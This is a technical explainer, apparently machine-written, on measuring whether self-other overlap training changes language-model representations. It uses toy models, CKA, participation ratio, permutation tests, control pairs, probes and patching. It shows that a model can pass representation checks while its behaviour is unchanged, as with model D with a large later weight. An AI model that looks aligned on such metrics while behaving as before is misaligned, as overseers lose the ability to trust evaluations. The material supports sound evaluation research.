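Model D represents self and other more similarly than the base model does, while still keeping the questions apart. An alarm triggered by any fall in rank or similarity would also go off for D, because its participation ratio is down 28 percent. Averaging the two versions of each question before computing CKA removes the effect of the intended change. CKA with the base model is then 1.00 for D but 0.71 for C.

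No single measure identifies D as the best of the four. CKA is higher for the shrunken model A than for D, and the p-value is the same for A and D. The participation ratio is nearly the same for B and C, and the distance ratio is almost as good for C as for D. Average cosine similarity, which Dinh and Vo track alongside effective rank, is −0.14 in all five models when computed over all eight activations, because the self and other versions balance around zero. Over the self versions alone, it is 1 for B and between −0.33 and 0.03 for the others.

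### Few questions and noisy activations

With four questions, the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.042. Larger sets have too many pairings to list, so researchers draw shuffles at random. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many programs then report the share of shuffles that match or beat the correct pairing, which can be exactly zero. For model D, 20 random shuffles would all miss the correct pairing 43 percent of the time, and the program would then report p = 0. Counting the correct pairing as one of the results gives p = 1/21 in those cases. Rounding can break exact ties like those in B and C, so the program should treat nearly equal distances as equal.

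Some reference inputs have an order that a free shuffle would destroy. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, shifts the whole sequence of time windows by the same number of steps, wrapping the end around to the start. This keeps neighbouring windows together, but *n* windows allow only *n* pairings. With four windows, the p-value would be at least 1/4, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 20 windows.

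Noise can raise the participation ratio enough to hide a collapse. If each coordinate of model B had measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variances would be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and the participation ratio would rise from 1.00 to 2.67, close to the base model's 2.78. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this upward bias for activations averaged over many contexts and adds that having few samples biases the ratio downwards. To correct for noise, it splits the contexts into two halves and uses the covariance between them, where independent noise averages out. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives a corrected formula for the participation ratio and also applies it to a language model.

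### Why model D may still treat self and other differently

Model D still encodes who a question is about in its third coordinate, with 0.1 for self and −0.1 for other. If the next layer multiplies that coordinate by ten, it gets back exactly the base model's activations, and the answers don't change.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this freedom in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The next layer can cancel any invertible linear map, as in the argument for CCA's invariance. Model A multiplies all three coordinates by 0.1, and model D multiplies them by 1, 1 and 0.1. Both maps are invertible, so later layers can undo them, but not the maps in B and C, where at least one factor is zero.

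Undoing the change in the next layer makes the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Braun and colleagues show that, with suitably scaled random noise in the weights, the expected loss grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared weights of the next layer. If the base model's next weight on the third coordinate is 1, that coordinate contributes 8 × 1² + 1² = 9 to this sum over the eight inputs. In model D, with a next weight of 10, it contributes 8 × 0.1² + 10² = 100.08. A loss on the distance within pairs encourages this combination of small activations and a large next weight, which ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would discourage.

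The self–other difference accounts for only 0.01/4.01, or 0.25 percent, of the variance in D, compared with 20 percent in the base model. A network can still use a feature that explains little of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by both an easy and a hard feature, without errors on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, also confirmed that the network used these activations to produce its answers.

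CKA doesn't show whether the distinction has shrunk or disappeared, since it is 0.99999 between D and a copy of D with the third coordinate set to zero. A linear probe does, as long as researchers refit it after training. A probe fitted to the base model to predict +1 for self and −1 for other would return 0.1 and −0.1 in D, while a refitted probe would return +1 and −1.

### Trained pairs and control pairs

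Training can also make a network ignore differences that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes this problem in image networks. Researchers therefore also need control pairs, held out of training, whose two versions should stay distinct.

Suppose the first two questions in the example ask which room to recommend, and the last two ask where someone thinks an object is. Developers want the model to recommend a room to Bob as honestly as it would to itself, but it must still account for the possibility that Bob's beliefs differ from its own. The trained pairs therefore come from the recommendation questions, and the control pairs come from the belief questions.

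Model E reduces the third coordinate to ±0.1 for the recommendation questions and leaves it at ±1 for the belief questions.

| Measure | Base | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, trained pairs | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Squared distance, control pairs | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Squared distance, average of all pairs | 4 | 0.04 | 2.02 |
| Participation ratio, all questions | 2.78 | 2.01 | 2.46 |
| Linear CKA with the base model, all questions | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

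D and E have identical activations for the recommendation questions, so no measure computed on the trained pairs alone can distinguish them. Averaging over all the pairs makes E look like a half-failed version of D. The participation ratio and CKA differ slightly once the belief questions are included, but neither shows which model made the right change.

A clearer measure is the share of distance that remains in the trained pairs divided by the share that remains in the control pairs. In A, B, C and D, both shares are 1 percent, so the ratio is 1. In E, the trained pairs keep 1 percent of their distance and the control pairs keep all of it, so the ratio is 0.01. The four original models reduced the difference between self and other whether or not the question depended on that difference.

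Even this comparison doesn't show how the models behave. Suppose a later layer computes 0.5 + *w* × (third coordinate), and the model answers as if the question were about itself whenever the result is positive. The table shows whether the self and other versions of the question then get the same kind of answer.

| Model | Later weight *w* | Recommendation questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|
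| Base | 1 | Different | Different |
| D | 1 | Same | Same |
| D | 10 | Different | Different |
| E | 1 | Same | Different |
| E | 10 | Different | Different |

Only E with a later weight of 1 does what the developers want. D with a weight of 1 recommends rooms honestly but also attributes its own beliefs to Bob. D with a weight of 10 answers exactly as the base model does, despite the 99 percent drop in distance. A patching test would distinguish the two versions of D. When the weight is 10, changing the third coordinate from 0.1 to −0.1 moves the output from 1.5 to −0.5, which changes the answer. When the weight is 1, the same change moves the output only from 0.6 to 0.4, and the answer stays the same.

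Researchers have often tested behaviour on control prompts without measuring distances on them. Carauleanu and colleagues tested behaviour with the Perspectives scenario but measured overlap only on prompts about stealing. Their results don't show whether training brought self and other together everywhere, as in D, or only where intended, as in E. In the persona experiments by Gautam and colleagues, only the control prompts about harmless figures revealed the damage.

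Irpan and colleagues chose training settings by the harmonic mean of the score for the unwanted behaviour and the score for helpfulness, which is low when either score is low. If D with a weight of 1 scores 100 percent on honest recommendations and 0 percent on Bob's beliefs, its ordinary average is 50 percent but its harmonic mean is 0.

### The order of checks on a real model

The checks that need only stored activations come first, because they are cheap and some failures make later numbers meaningless.

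1. Before training, choose the layers, the token positions and the prompts. The prompts should include the training pairs, new pairs of the same kind, control pairs and unrelated questions. Save the original model's activations and answers for all of them, and decide how much loss on the control tests is acceptable.
2. After training, run the same prompts and compare the total variance and the average length of the activations in each layer. If a layer's variance is close to zero, it has collapsed, and its CKA and participation ratio are unreliable.
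3. Compare the raw distance within pairs with the distance ratio. If the distance has fallen and the ratio hasn't, the likely cause is norm shrinkage, as in model A.
4. Run the permutation test on the pairings. A high p-value points to a layer that no longer separates the questions, as in B.
5. Compare the participation ratio with its original value, and compute CKA on the average of each pair's two versions. A drop in this CKA points to lost information about the questions, as in C.
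6. Compare the remaining distance in the control pairs with that in the trained pairs.
7. Fit new probes for the distinctions that should survive, and use patching to test whether the model's answers depend on them.
8. Test the model's answers on new prompts of the trained kind, on control prompts and on general tasks.
9. Repeat the measurements on several random seeds and on a comparison model trained with the same loss on mismatched pairs.

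A bad result in steps 2 to 6 is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that training failed, because BCT worked despite increasing the activation distance. The decision to keep the model should be based on the behavioural tests in step 8.

Good results in the earlier steps can't replace them either. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows this for the effective rank of a model's weights. Adding a random update to Qwen3-0.6B that was the same size as its real post-training update changed the effective rank by only 0.5 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. The real update changed the rank by 0.13 percent and turned the base model into a working assistant. A random update of matching size is therefore a useful second comparison in step 9.

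### What to report

A report should give the raw distance, the distance ratio, the total variance and the participation ratio for each layer, before and after training. One average over all layers can hide local damage. Liu and colleagues found that collapse was strongest in the middle and late layers, and that training on mathematics reduced the rank in only one band of those layers. Their side-by-side plots of effective rank, CKA and cosine similarity before and after centring are a good example.

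The base model, A and D all have a p-value of 1/24 despite very different distances, so the p-value should be reported with an effect size, as Gröger and colleagues recommend. Testing more layers also requires a stricter threshold for each one. For 32 layers, a simple correction divides 0.05 by 32, which gives a threshold of about 0.0016. Reaching it takes at least 639 shuffles, rather than the usual 200.

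A report should list distances and behavioural scores for trained and control prompts in separate columns, along with the number of prompts and the variation between seeds. It should also give distances without any scaling factor used in training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) multiplies its activation loss by 0.0001, as Irpan and colleagues do, because activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more. The four altered models have an MSE of 0.0133. If that number were a logged loss scaled by this factor, the actual MSE would be 133.
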